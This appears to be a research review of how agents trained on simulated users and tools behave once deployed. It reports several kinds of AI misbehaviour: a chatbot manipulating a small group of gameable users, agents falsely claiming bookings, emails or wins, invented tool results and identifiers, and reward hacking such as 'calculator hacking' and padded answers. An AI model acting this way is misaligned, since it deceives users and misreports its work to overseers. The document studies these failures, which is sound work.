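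The chatbot could get the most approval by treating the two groups differently. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that each user approves of only one kind of reply. Giving everyone responsible advice would then get approval from 98% of users, and encouraging everyone would get it from 2%. A chatbot that uses the descriptions to tell the groups apart could get approval from all of them. To teach this, training only has to reinforce encouragement when certain cues are present and discourage it when they are absent, without any instruction to look for vulnerable people.

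Williams and colleagues found that the model learned manipulative tactics even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to them, while it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It also learned them when the descriptions of these users didn't say they were gullible, so it could use other cues. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. A trial with a few hundred people could also easily miss the behavior if it reported only averages.

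In another setting, the model's booking tool failed but the simulated user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All the victims were simulated, and the researchers chose which ones would reward harmful advice. The study therefore meets only the first condition. Williams and colleagues say that a trial with real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

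If some real people give such advice a thumbs-up, the tactic isn't strictly a simulator exploit, because it would raise approval from both simulated and real users. The problem would be using approval as the score, and a more realistic simulated user wouldn't fix that.

### If a simulated user misjudges persuasion

One more attempt to persuade somebody is worth roughly

value = a · G − ℓ · C

where a is how much the attempt raises the chance that the person agrees, G is what agreement is worth, ℓ is how much it raises the chance that they leave, and C is the cost of losing them. A simulated user that overestimates a or underestimates ℓ makes the agent pushier than it should be. The opposite errors make it too timid, and also make its persuasion look less effective in testing than it is with people. The simulated negotiator in *Deal or No Deal?* underestimated ℓ, as did the simulated customer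 in the worked sales example.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. In some conversations, GPT-4o had instructions to pursue a hidden aim, which could be harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction. This average includes conversations without a hidden aim, so it isn't the effect of manipulation alone.

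Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. Predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions partly tracked who would be persuaded. But even the best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting no change for anyone. Llama-3.1-70B was off by 16.6.

On average, GPT-4o predicted changes 1.3 points too low, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama predicted changes 2.1 and 2.8 points too high. If these models made the same errors when playing the user, GPT-4o would reward persuasion too little and the other two would reward it too much. But predicting a rating from a transcript is a different task from playing a person, so this is a guess.

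Like a judge's generosity, such errors matter most if they depend on the agent's tactic. For three of the models, accuracy didn't differ significantly between kinds of conversation, but Llama overestimated persuasion more when the hidden aim was harmful. An agent trained with Llama as the simulated user might therefore learn harmful steering in particular.

In the same study, Shen and colleagues applied earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the conversations. Only one of nine measures, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. This is a reason to measure effects on people as well as tactics. Because GPT-4o received its aims as instructions, the study can't show that any tactic came from training.

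### Live sales, and customers who leave

Real people might correct pushy agents by leaving. In the negotiation experiment they did leave, and the rate of deals fell from 76.5% to 57.2%. A drop that large would usually show up with about 100 negotiations per agent.

On a shop's website, leaving is much harder to interpret, because most visitors leave without buying anyway. If 2.2% of visitors normally buy something and a pushy agent drives away one buyer in twenty, the share who buy would fall to 2.09%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, the shop would need about 280,000 visitors with the pushy agent and another 280,000 without it.

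*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial large enough to detect such effects. A sales agent called Javo was tested with simulated customers and then, unchanged, on 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors. With simulated customers, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10 and the best general-purpose model scored 6.21. On the live sites, visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead than those who chatted with GPT-5.2, which had the same tools.

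Javo learned from 4.6 million real commercial conversations rather than from a simulated customer, so the trial doesn't meet the first condition. It also learned to prefer replies followed by a purchase or other progress over replies followed by the customer stalling or leaving.

Auditors found false urgency, false scarcity or invented popularity in 0.01% of Javo's messages and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's. They read about 2,000 randomly chosen conversations per agent, so these rates come from only a handful of messages. Both agents had instructions and filters against such tactics, which makes it hard to tell what either had learned to do. The auditors had a separate category for pressing on after a clear refusal, but the published results don't give its rate. Complaints and returns were no higher with Javo than without an agent.

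One comparison in the trial suggests that simulated scores alone would be a poor safeguard. A version of Javo without training against invented discounts and unsupported claims scored 7.13 with simulated customers, slightly above the finished agent. The difference is within chance, but the simulated customers didn't score this version lower for lacking that training. It never went live. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and doesn't claim that the statistics were independently reviewed, which is another reason for caution about the results.

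None of these studies follows a pressure tactic from training on simulated people into live sales, debt collection or customer service. Live trials can also miss later harm. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes a 14-day test of automated sales calls that measured purchases over three days. A customer who bought under pressure and then stopped answering the company's calls would count as a success. Javo's trial lasted five months and subtracted refunds, but didn't measure whether customers came back in later years.

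Leaving also protects people less when they can't easily go elsewhere or when the company benefits if they give up. A debtor who stops replying still owes the money. A customer who abandons a refund request saves the company the refund, and the company might even carelessly record the case as resolved. Developers who train on such outcomes could reinforce the pushy tactics, which is a risk of learning from live feedback.

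Being able to leave also doesn't protect the people the manipulative chatbot learned to target. It selected users who liked its harmful advice, so they had no immediate reason to leave, and they gave the developer positive ratings of the conversation.

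## What happens when agents trained on simulated tools call real services?

In two studies, agents that learned to search with a simulated search engine also worked well with a real one. The evidence is much thinner for tools that need exact parameters and identifiers, such as a booking system or a factory database. Most of it comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately disrupted the tools. These show how agents react when a tool doesn't work as expected, which is only part of what happens when an agent moves from a simulated service to a live one.

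### Rejected, ignored or misunderstood

Suppose an agent finds holiday homes for customers. The search tool's documentation lists two parameters, a city and a maximum price. For a customer with a dog, the agent adds a third, "pets = true," which doesn't exist. In training, a language model simulates the search tool. It infers what the filter is for and makes up five homes in Lisbon that accept dogs. The simulated customer is satisfied, so training reinforces the use of the invented filter.

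A real service could respond to the same call in three ways.

| Response | What the agent receives | What the customer may get |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects the call | An error saying that "pets" is not a valid parameter | A delay while the agent searches again and reads the listings |
| It ignores the filter | Homes in Lisbon within the price limit, with or without dogs allowed | A home that turns the dog away |
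| It does something else | Homes where the owner's pets live, because the service uses "pets" for that | A home with two resident cats |

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists documented faults that resemble each row. A log-search tool's description gave "1h ago" as a default time, but the tool rejected calls that used it. A tool for network records had a misleading filter description and returned every record instead of only the matching ones. In tau-bench, the customer-service test, a tool described as finding direct flights searches for flights with one stop. These mistakes came from the tools' descriptions, so they show how software can respond to a bad call, but they don't show that simulator training causes such calls.

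An ignored filter is the hardest of the three to notice. A rejection produces an error that the agent can read and the developer can count, but a service that ignores a filter returns an ordinary list of homes and records a successful call. If a quarter of the homes accept dogs, about a quarter of the bookings will be right by chance. A service that does something else may not report an error either, but its results are more likely to look odd.

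The agent could catch an ignored filter by checking the results. If a quarter of homes accept dogs, five random homes will all accept them only about once in 1,000 searches (0.25⁵), so checking five results would nearly always reveal the problem. If 90% of homes accept dogs, the same check would miss the problem 59% of the time. The agent can't check at all if the listings don't mention dogs, or if the tool performs an action and returns only "done." An agent that practiced with a tool that applied every filter had no reason to learn to check, because checking took extra steps and never changed the outcome.

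### How well simulated tools imitate refusals

The holiday-home example assumes that simulated tools accept calls that real ones would refuse. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. They took 50 recorded calls to the real service, half of which had failed, and replayed them in simulation. Before each replay, they recreated the account's state so that the simulated tool couldn't fail merely because a contact or calendar was missing.

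| What the simulated tools were based on | Accepted, though the real service refused | Refused, though the real service accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 8 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Documentation and recorded calls | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The tools based only on documentation were right 58% of the time, not much better than chance. An agent trained on them could learn to make invalid calls and to avoid valid ones. Avoiding valid calls isn't an exploit, but it would make the agent less useful. The better tools drew on recorded failures, which the researchers had provoked by leaving out required fields, using values of the wrong type or combining contradictory parameters. The comparison covers a single app, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

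Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, found a similar weakness across many more services. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 requests and responses from over 7,000 online services. GPT-4o then rated simulated responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the documentation and the request. These are the ratings for services that MirrorAPI had not seen in training:

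| Simulator | Calls that had succeeded | Calls that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructed | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| o1-preview, instructed | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.9 | 8.3 |

The stronger general-purpose model was better at imitating a service's response to a successful call, but no better when the call failed. MirrorAPI did much better on failed calls, probably because Guo and colleagues kept around 10,000 of them in its training data. They kept only failures caused by bad parameters, so MirrorAPI had little chance to learn about lost connections and overloaded servers.

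The same study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA, an open model for tool use, as agents on 158 requests. Each agent worked with the real services, with GPT-4o simulating them, and with MirrorAPI simulating them. The agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real services, but significantly less often with GPT-4o as the simulator.

So a simulator can be bad at refusing invalid calls and still make agents look worse than they are. Simulated customers on tau-bench, by contrast, mostly made agents look better than they are. The comparison of simulated and real tools left out the situations in which simulated tools are least reliable, because the researchers discarded requests for which any real service was unavailable. They also trained no agents in these environments. Matching success rates for existing agents are a good sign, but like the ranking tests of simulated users,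 they don't show what an agent would learn to exploit.

### An empty result that looked like good news

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a call that failed without an error. A factory analytics agent built on the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B was asked about defects at the bonding station. The station's identifier in the database was S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1," an identifier it had made up, and the query returned no rows. The agent concluded that there were no defects and reported that quality was excellent, but the bonding station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

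Here the database applied the filter as written, but no record matched the value, so it returned an empty list. This error is as hard to notice as an ignored filter, because an empty list is also the correct result for a station without defects.

In a controlled test with 72 questions about six kinds of factory and warehouse, the agent invented identifiers in 31 cases (43%). Chethan reports that 27 of these calls returned nothing and only 4 produced an error, but the study's table counts the 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions, so the split is uncertain. When the tools accepted only identifiers from a list, the agent invented none. If it tried "BOND-1," the system rejected the call and listed the valid stations, and the agent tried again with S4.

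Replacing a silent failure with a rejection was therefore enough to correct the behavior without retraining. Chethan's system also gave the agent background about each station, but Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of allowed values would probably have prevented most of the invented ones.

The case doesn't show that simulator training causes this behavior. Nobody had trained the agent on these tools, and the factory data came from a simulation. Real factories have far more stations and messier names, so inventions could be more frequent there, but the study doesn't test this.

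### The same weaknesses with a live mapping service

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained agents in a sandbox, a closed program that stands in for real services. Its 12 simulated tools looked up places in Beijing and calculated distances and ticket prices. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples of successful runs. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format.

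Both agents became very good at the sandbox's ordinary tasks. The researchers then changed the tools:

- *A tool returned nothing, without an error.* Both agents lost accuracy, and they lost more the longer they had trained.
- *A tool reported that it was out of service and named a replacement.* The reinforcement-learning agent usually adapted. The imitating agent often continued as if its first call had worked.
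- *A necessary tool failed and had no replacement.* Neither agent often admitted that the task was impossible. The imitating agent did so in at most 0.3% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the model before training.

When a tool failed, the reinforcement-learning agent usually recognized the failure but often invented an answer anyway. In one example, it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 meters.

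Lv and colleagues argue that agents learn to always answer because every training task had a solution, so giving up was never rewarded. This fits the definition of a simulator exploit fairly well, because always answering is a good strategy in a sandbox where every task is solvable but a bad one where services break down.

To check whether their sandbox had caused these results, the researchers replaced its distance tool with driving distances from Amap, a live Chinese mapping service. They retrained and tested both agents on the new data. As before, both agents did worse after empty replies, the imitating agent ignored redirections, and neither often refused an impossible task.

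| | Tested in the sandbox | Tested with Amap data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the sandbox | Weaknesses found | Not tested |
| Trained with Amap data | Not tested | Same weaknesses found |

The weaknesses also appear in agents that learned from a real service's responses, so the sandbox's made-up distances don't explain them. This suggests that the cause is training on tasks that always work out, whether the tools are real or simulated. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent trained in the sandbox starts using Amap and has to handle unfamiliar formats and error codes that the retrained agents had already seen. That comparison, missing from the top right of the table, matters most for persistence and would only require testing the original agents with the new tool.

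The experiment also replaced only one of the 12 tools, and the researchers still introduced the disturbances themselves, so these may differ in type and frequency from the failures of live services.

### Training with disturbed tools

*AgentRobustBench* tests many more models, 21 in all, on 22 kinds of disturbance. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues linked each kind to a reported software fault or an earlier study, although some of the links are loose. They applied the disturbances to 199 short tasks from existing tests. Noisy text, such as typing errors and rephrased requests, lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding confusing duplicates of the right tool usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points.

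Misleading descriptions and names reduced performance the most, by about 40 points on average. In a typical case, the user asks for the cheapest option, and the agent picks a tool with "Budget" in its name even though the description lists a higher cost. Runtime errors, such as a timeout or an overloaded server, reduced performance by about 30 points. Larger models weren't reliably better at handling either problem.

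The test made the first call fail every time, so the 30-point drop measures the accuracy agents lose when a call fails, not what they lose in ordinary use. If 2% of real calls failed this way, accuracy on tasks with a single call would drop by only about 0.6 points. Longer tasks would be more likely to include a failure, and about a third of tasks with 20 calls would have at least one.

The most useful result on persistence comes from comparing versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. These figures, partly calculated from the published results, show the share of tasks each version solved.

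| Tool training | No disturbance | After a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training the model to imitate examples in which nothing went wrong almost eliminated its ability to recover from errors but didn't change its ordinary performance, so a developer who tested only with working tools would not have noticed. Reinforcement learning on clean examples caused a much smaller drop of 5 points, which could partly be due to chance. Two other small models trained with the same method also did slightly worse after errors than their untrained versions. But four of five larger models trained with other methods did at least as well as their untrained counterparts, so tool training doesn't always have this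 effect.

The last row shows a test of domain randomization. The researchers replaced the clean training examples with ones that contained noisy text, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions. They deliberately left out runtime errors, but the loss from those errors still shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or about 27%. The loss from misleading descriptions, which were part of the training, shrank by a similar proportion.

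Zhou, Yuan and colleagues think training on disturbed examples made the model more persistent. After an error, the version trained on clean examples made no further call in 380 cases, often telling the user to try again later. The version trained on disturbed examples made no further call in about 240 cases. It solved 106 more tasks but made 34 more wrong calls.

This persistence would help with some errors from live services but not others. Retrying makes sense when a search times out, but retrying a payment that timed out could charge the customer twice, because the first attempt may have gone through. The test also gives full credit for repeating a correct call after the service has rejected the agent's credentials, although a real service would probably reject them again. Because the errors are artificial and no live service is involved, a habit of retrying can only help the agent's score,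 and it could itself turn out to be a simulator exploit.

Lv and colleagues got larger improvements by adding disturbances to the examples their agent learned to imitate. With 30% of the examples disturbed, the fully trained agent recognized 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. When a tool named a replacement, the agent's accuracy dropped by 5.3 points instead of 45.3, so it evidently hadn't just learned to refuse everything. But its training included the same general kinds of disturbance as the test, so the improvement is less surprising than the one for unseen runtime errors.

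### Search agents that worked with a live engine

Unlike the mapping experiment, *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained with a simulated search engine to agents trained with a real one. It tests all of them with live Google results on seven sets of factual questions. The simulated engine was a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on queries and documents from a real search engine. It returned five short documents for each query.

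| Size of the simulated engine | Result with live Google search |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | The agent learned to use the real engine effectively |
| 7 billion | About as good as training with a real engine |
| 14 billion | Better than training with a real engine |

The simulated engine's instructions included the question and the correct answer, to make up for gaps in its knowledge, so even a badly worded query could return the right answer. Agents could have exploited this obvious flaw by learning to write careless queries. If they did, the habit hurt their performance less than the training helped it. The study measures correct answers, not the quality of the queries, so it can't show whether the habit appeared.

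One reason for the good results may be that the simulated engine got worse on purpose. Changing one word in its instructions, from "useful" to "noisy," made it return unhelpful documents. The probability of this at training step i was

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and end, m is the total number of steps, and b was normally 4. Halfway through training, the probability had made only a third of its total change. The agent could therefore learn the basics with good results before it had to cope with bad ones. A real search engine offers no such control, and Sun and colleagues say that its unpredictable results can make training unstable.

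The agents did find one way to cheat. When the reward depended on an exact match with the correct answer, they tended to write very long answers to increase the chance of including it. Sun and colleagues changed the reward to

reward = 2 · shared words / (words in the agent's answer + words in the correct answer)

A nine-word answer that contains the one-word correct answer now earns only 0.2. Giving long answers was reward hacking but not a simulator exploit, because it would have earned the same undeserved reward with a real search engine.

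In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each agent act as its own search simulator during training. The agent writes a query, makes up the search results and then answers from them. The trained agents also worked with a real search engine without further training, which the researchers describe as preliminary evidence of transfer.

An agent can learn to search by consulting its own memory, probably because the models had already learned many of the answers but didn't retrieve them reliably. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B produced the correct answer to 87.2% of the questions in one set at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with about 35% on a single attempt. Most of the question sets in the study draw on Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen during their original training. A model can imitate a search engine for such facts, but it can't supply facts like which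 hotel rooms are free tonight or that a factory calls its bonding station S4.

### Which tools are likely to transfer

The favorable results come from agents using a search engine to find well-known facts. A search engine accepts almost any text, so almost no call is invalid. It returns documents that the agent can read and compare, and a bad query only wastes time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents will perform with tools that need exact identifiers, hold private or changing data, or carry out actions that are hard to undo.

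For structured tools, clear error messages seem to help most. The factory agent corrected itself when the system rejected its invented station and listed the real ones, and the reinforcement-learning agent in the Beijing sandbox adapted when a tool's response named its replacement. Both kinds of agent in that sandbox struggled with empty replies. A habit of sending wrong parameters should therefore do less damage with a service that returns an explanatory error than with one that returns a result without reporting a problem.

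How well a simulator reproduces the real service also matters, especially when calls fail. Simulated tools based on recorded calls, including failed ones, were much closer to the real service than those based on documentation. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for a library of 50,011 tools that checks each call against fixed rules before a language model answers it. The simulator also sometimes returns a network failure or a message that the agent has made too many requests. The checks should prevent an agent from learning to invent required values or call tools that don't exist.

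An agent trained on a strict simulator, which returns an error for every bad call, can learn that no error means success. This habit would cause harm with a real service that ignores parameters it doesn't recognize, though not with one as strict as the simulator. Preparing an agent for a particular service would require a simulated tool that ignores whatever the real one ignores, and a score that depends on whether the customer got what they asked for.

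These are inferences from separate studies, which differ in their models, tasks and training methods. A direct test could use a single service that developers can set to reject or ignore unknown parameters. Researchers would train one agent on a simulated version, connect it to the real service under each setting, and count the invalid calls and the customers who got the wrong result.

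## Can fabricated tool results in deployed agents be traced to their training?

Fabricated tool results in deployed agents can only partly be traced to their training. Laboratory experiments show that training can teach an agent to hide or invent tool results, but they didn't involve real users. Reports from real use show that released agents do this too, but don't isolate the cause. The closest to a complete case is "calculator hacking," the ChatGPT behavior described in the first section.

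A fabricated tool result is an agent's false report of what it did or what a tool returned. For example, an agent may say it ran a test when it didn't, or cite results from a search that returned nothing. People usually see the agent's message but not the tool's records, so a false report can go unnoticed both in training, where it may earn reward, and in deployment.

### False reports to real people

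In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes false claims in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

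Some of the false claims began with a real event. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents promoted it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Later emails claimed that Heifer had tested and adopted the tool and was deploying it globally.

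The agents' next campaign, for a puzzle game, started without any such misunderstanding. Most of the agents were accurate at first, but false claims appeared after five to ten emails, including invented teachers who used the game in class, testimonials from them, and player counts. In the reasoning recorded before the invented counts, the agents mentioned only the need for growth numbers "to demonstrate relevance."

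In other cases, agents falsely reported their own actions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent emails and set up landing pages for its online shop, until a reader pointed out that it had done neither. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong when it hadn't matched any pieces. OpenAI's o3 announced that it had won a vote on whether it should stay in charge of a project, but it hadn't checked the votes, and 9 of the 13 were against it.

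These examples show that the behavior occurs outside tests, but they are a poor basis for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful. The Claude agents often sent five to ten emails before they began inventing things, so Gemini may have stopped before it reached that point. GPT-5 also sent seven, and some contained invented endorsements.

### How common it is in ChatGPT

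Williams and colleagues counted several kinds of false report in their study of ChatGPT conversations. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, looked at the last reply in each sampled conversation, together with the model's private reasoning, and decided whether it showed a particular behavior. These are the rates per 100,000 replies for two models, GPT-5.2 (measured from December 2025 to January 2026) and GPT-5.4 (measured in March 2026):

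| Behavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have finished a task that it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Claims personal experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool result in about one reply in 480. At that rate, someone who received 20 replies a day would see about 15 such cases a year. The sample excluded business customers, coding agents, developers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about the work in which agents use tools most heavily.

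The rate of invented tool results tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The samples contained about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, so chance can't explain the increase. Changes in what people asked for don't explain much of it either. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real users' conversations with GPT-5.2, the grader found 198.2 cases per 100,000, nearly the rate GPT-5.4 later showed in use. The cause therefore seems to be mainly the new model or the software around it, but this evidence doesn't identify any particular part of the model's training.

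OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, uses a broader definition of deception that includes overconfidence and invented citations. Monitors that read the models' reasoning found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's ordinary traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. The eight kinds of deception that Williams and colleagues tracked add up to less than 1% for GPT-5.2, so figures like these depend heavily on definitions and graders.

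The fall from 7.7% to 1.6% looks like a large gain in honesty, but OpenAI also tested both models on tasks they couldn't properly complete:

| Situation | GPT-5.1 deceptive | GPT-5.2 deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Every call to the browsing tool returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding task designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
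| Question about a missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.2 was no more honest about a broken browsing tool than GPT-5.1, and it did worse on the other tests. Some of the apparent decline in coding is arguably harmless. When a task didn't match the code provided, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI regards as a good-faith attempt. Even so, the table suggests that GPT-5.2 had lost some specific bad habits that were common in ordinary traffic without becoming more honest in general.

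### Explanations and what they predict

An agent could fabricate a tool result for at least five reasons, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Where false reports should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded convincing reports that nobody checked | Where the grader couldn't see the tool's records | Scoring reports against those records |
| The model imitates people who really did the work | Where people would normally mention doing it | Training examples that match what the model can do |
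| The model has lost the record of what it did | In answers about earlier steps | Restoring the record |
| The software lets the model write the tool's reply | Where the tool's log shows no call | Stopping the model's text after each call |
| The instructions leave no room to admit failure | Where the user demands a fixed format | Allowing "I couldn't do this" as an answer |

A fabricated tool result would be a simulator exploit only if training rewarded fabrication because a flaw in the simulated users, tools or scoring let it go unchecked.

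A model can learn to fabricate through imitation, without being rewarded for it. Language models first learn from text written by people, and someone who writes "I ran this and got 12" has usually run it. A model that continues such text in the most likely way will sometimes claim to have done things it can't do. Several claims in the AI Village fit this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 told the makers of a games channel that it had followed them "for years," and o3 insisted that it had a phone it could use to call venues.

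Some of o3's inventions look like improvised role-play. When the agents had to create personal websites, o3 made up a person called Alex Doe. Rewards in training could still explain this, even though it's hard to see what o3 gained from it. A model that learned to fill gaps with plausible details because graders liked complete answers would keep doing so when nobody was scoring it.

The invented player numbers would have helped the agents' campaign if journalists had believed them, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the fabrication. Promotional emails written by people are full of impressive numbers, so imitation alone could produce the same claim. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure the behavior before and after reinforcement learning.

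If an agent loses the record that it made something up, a harmless invention can become a false report. Many reasoning models reason privately before they reply, and some systems remove that reasoning from what the model sees later. If the user then asks how the model got a figure, it has to guess. Agents that run for weeks also compress their notes. Tekofsky describes how o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account and proposed a placeholder name and password. If the compressed notes kept the name but not the fact that it was made up, o3 would later treat the account as real. Tekofsky found that o3 invented placeholders and forgot they were fake far more than the other agents did.

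But a lost record can't explain the emails about Heifer, because Opus 4.1's notes contained both the charity's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim that it had validated the tool. Opus 4.1 still told other charities about the validation.

The software explanation is the easiest to check. In a simple agent, the model writes a tool call as text. The software should then stop the model, run the tool and insert the real result. If the software doesn't stop it, the model goes on to write what a result would probably look like. The transcript then contains a convincing result, but the tool's own log shows no call. A developer who finds this pattern can fix the software without retraining the model.

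Strict formats account for part of GPT-5.2's poor result with missing images. Some prompts demanded only a whole number, and OpenAI concluded that the model had prioritized following the format over reporting that there was no image. With lenient formats, its failure rate fell from 88.8% to 54.0%, still well above GPT-5.1's 34.1%.

### Calculator hacking

Suppose a user asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper. A model engaged in calculator hacking might use the browser to multiply two numbers, get the correct product, and then answer as if it had looked up current prices. The user would believe the model had searched for prices, when its tool call had only done arithmetic.

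Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it as the most frequent misaligned behavior in the study. That implies a rate above the 322 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4's most common problem, presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise. If so, the rate of calculator hacking fell by a factor of at least 29 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, to 11.0 per 100,000. That decline may account for much of the drop in deception from 7.7% to 1.6%, which would explain why GPT-5.2 didn't improve when its browsing tool was broken.

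Most of the rival explanations fit this case badly:

- *Imitation.* People do type sums into search engines, but they rarely write about it as if they had researched the answer. Imitation also doesn't explain why the behavior appeared suddenly in one model of a series.
- *A lost record.* The false impression arises in the same reply as the tool call, when the model can still see what it did.
- *Software that lets the model write the reply.* The browser really does run and return a result.
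- *A strict format.* Nothing about an ordinary question forces the model to behave as if it had searched.

That leaves reward as the likeliest cause, which agrees with OpenAI's label of reward hacking.

An experiment with old conversations strengthens the case that the habit is in the model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, dating from 2023 and 2024. They removed the last reply from each and had newer models write a new one. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often as it had with its own users. It couldn't have been copying its own earlier behavior in the same conversation, because the earlier replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The habit also didn't depend on anything peculiar to what people asked in late 2025.

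Sheahan and Carroll write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially." Training could have taught this if it gave credit for using the web tool without checking whether the search was relevant. The model could then have earned the credit with almost no effort by sending the browser trivial arithmetic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what is presumably the same behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations," which suggests a different incentive. A model that searches has to cite what it finds and may lose points for a bad citation, while arithmetic needs no source. Checking that searches are relevant would remove the first incentive, but if the model is instead avoiding citations, the check might make it avoid searching even more.

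Neither the paper by Williams and colleagues nor the post by Sheahan and Carroll describes the flaw, shows how the behavior developed during training, or compares GPT-5.1 with a version trained without the flaw. Neither specifies whether the browser in training was real or simulated. If the browser was real and only the score was wrong, calculator hacking is reward hacking that doesn't depend on a simulated tool. It would then resemble the long answers that search agents learned to give in *ZeroSearch*.

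The later rates are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 is only about 22 replies in a sample of 200,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent reply in 10,000 would flag about 20, so GPT-5.2 may hardly have had the habit. GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 represents nearly 250 replies. The increase is too large to be sampling error, and suggests that the habit partly returned or never fully disappeared.

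The surrounding software also affects how often the behavior occurs. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was far too low, and Williams and colleagues blame most of the error on differences between the system they used to generate the replies and the one real users had. Apparently the same model showed the behavior much less often in one technical setting than in another. The rate in production depends on both the weights and the software, so researchers have to hold the software constant to attribute the behavior to training.

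### Fewer false reports in newer models

The most recent detailed figures come from tests and simulations of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test uses coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into false claims, such as having finished something, checked its work or had access to a tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In another test, where a question needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

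OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent this kind of deception, so the results reveal more about the effects of training than production rates do. But they don't show which part of training helped. OpenAI credits improvements at several stages, from the pretraining text to the grading during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged minor misbehavior in 13.62% of the tasks with Astra and 19.46% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover several kinds of misbehavior, but deception and reward hacking were among those flagged less often with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success were among the mildest and most frequent problems.

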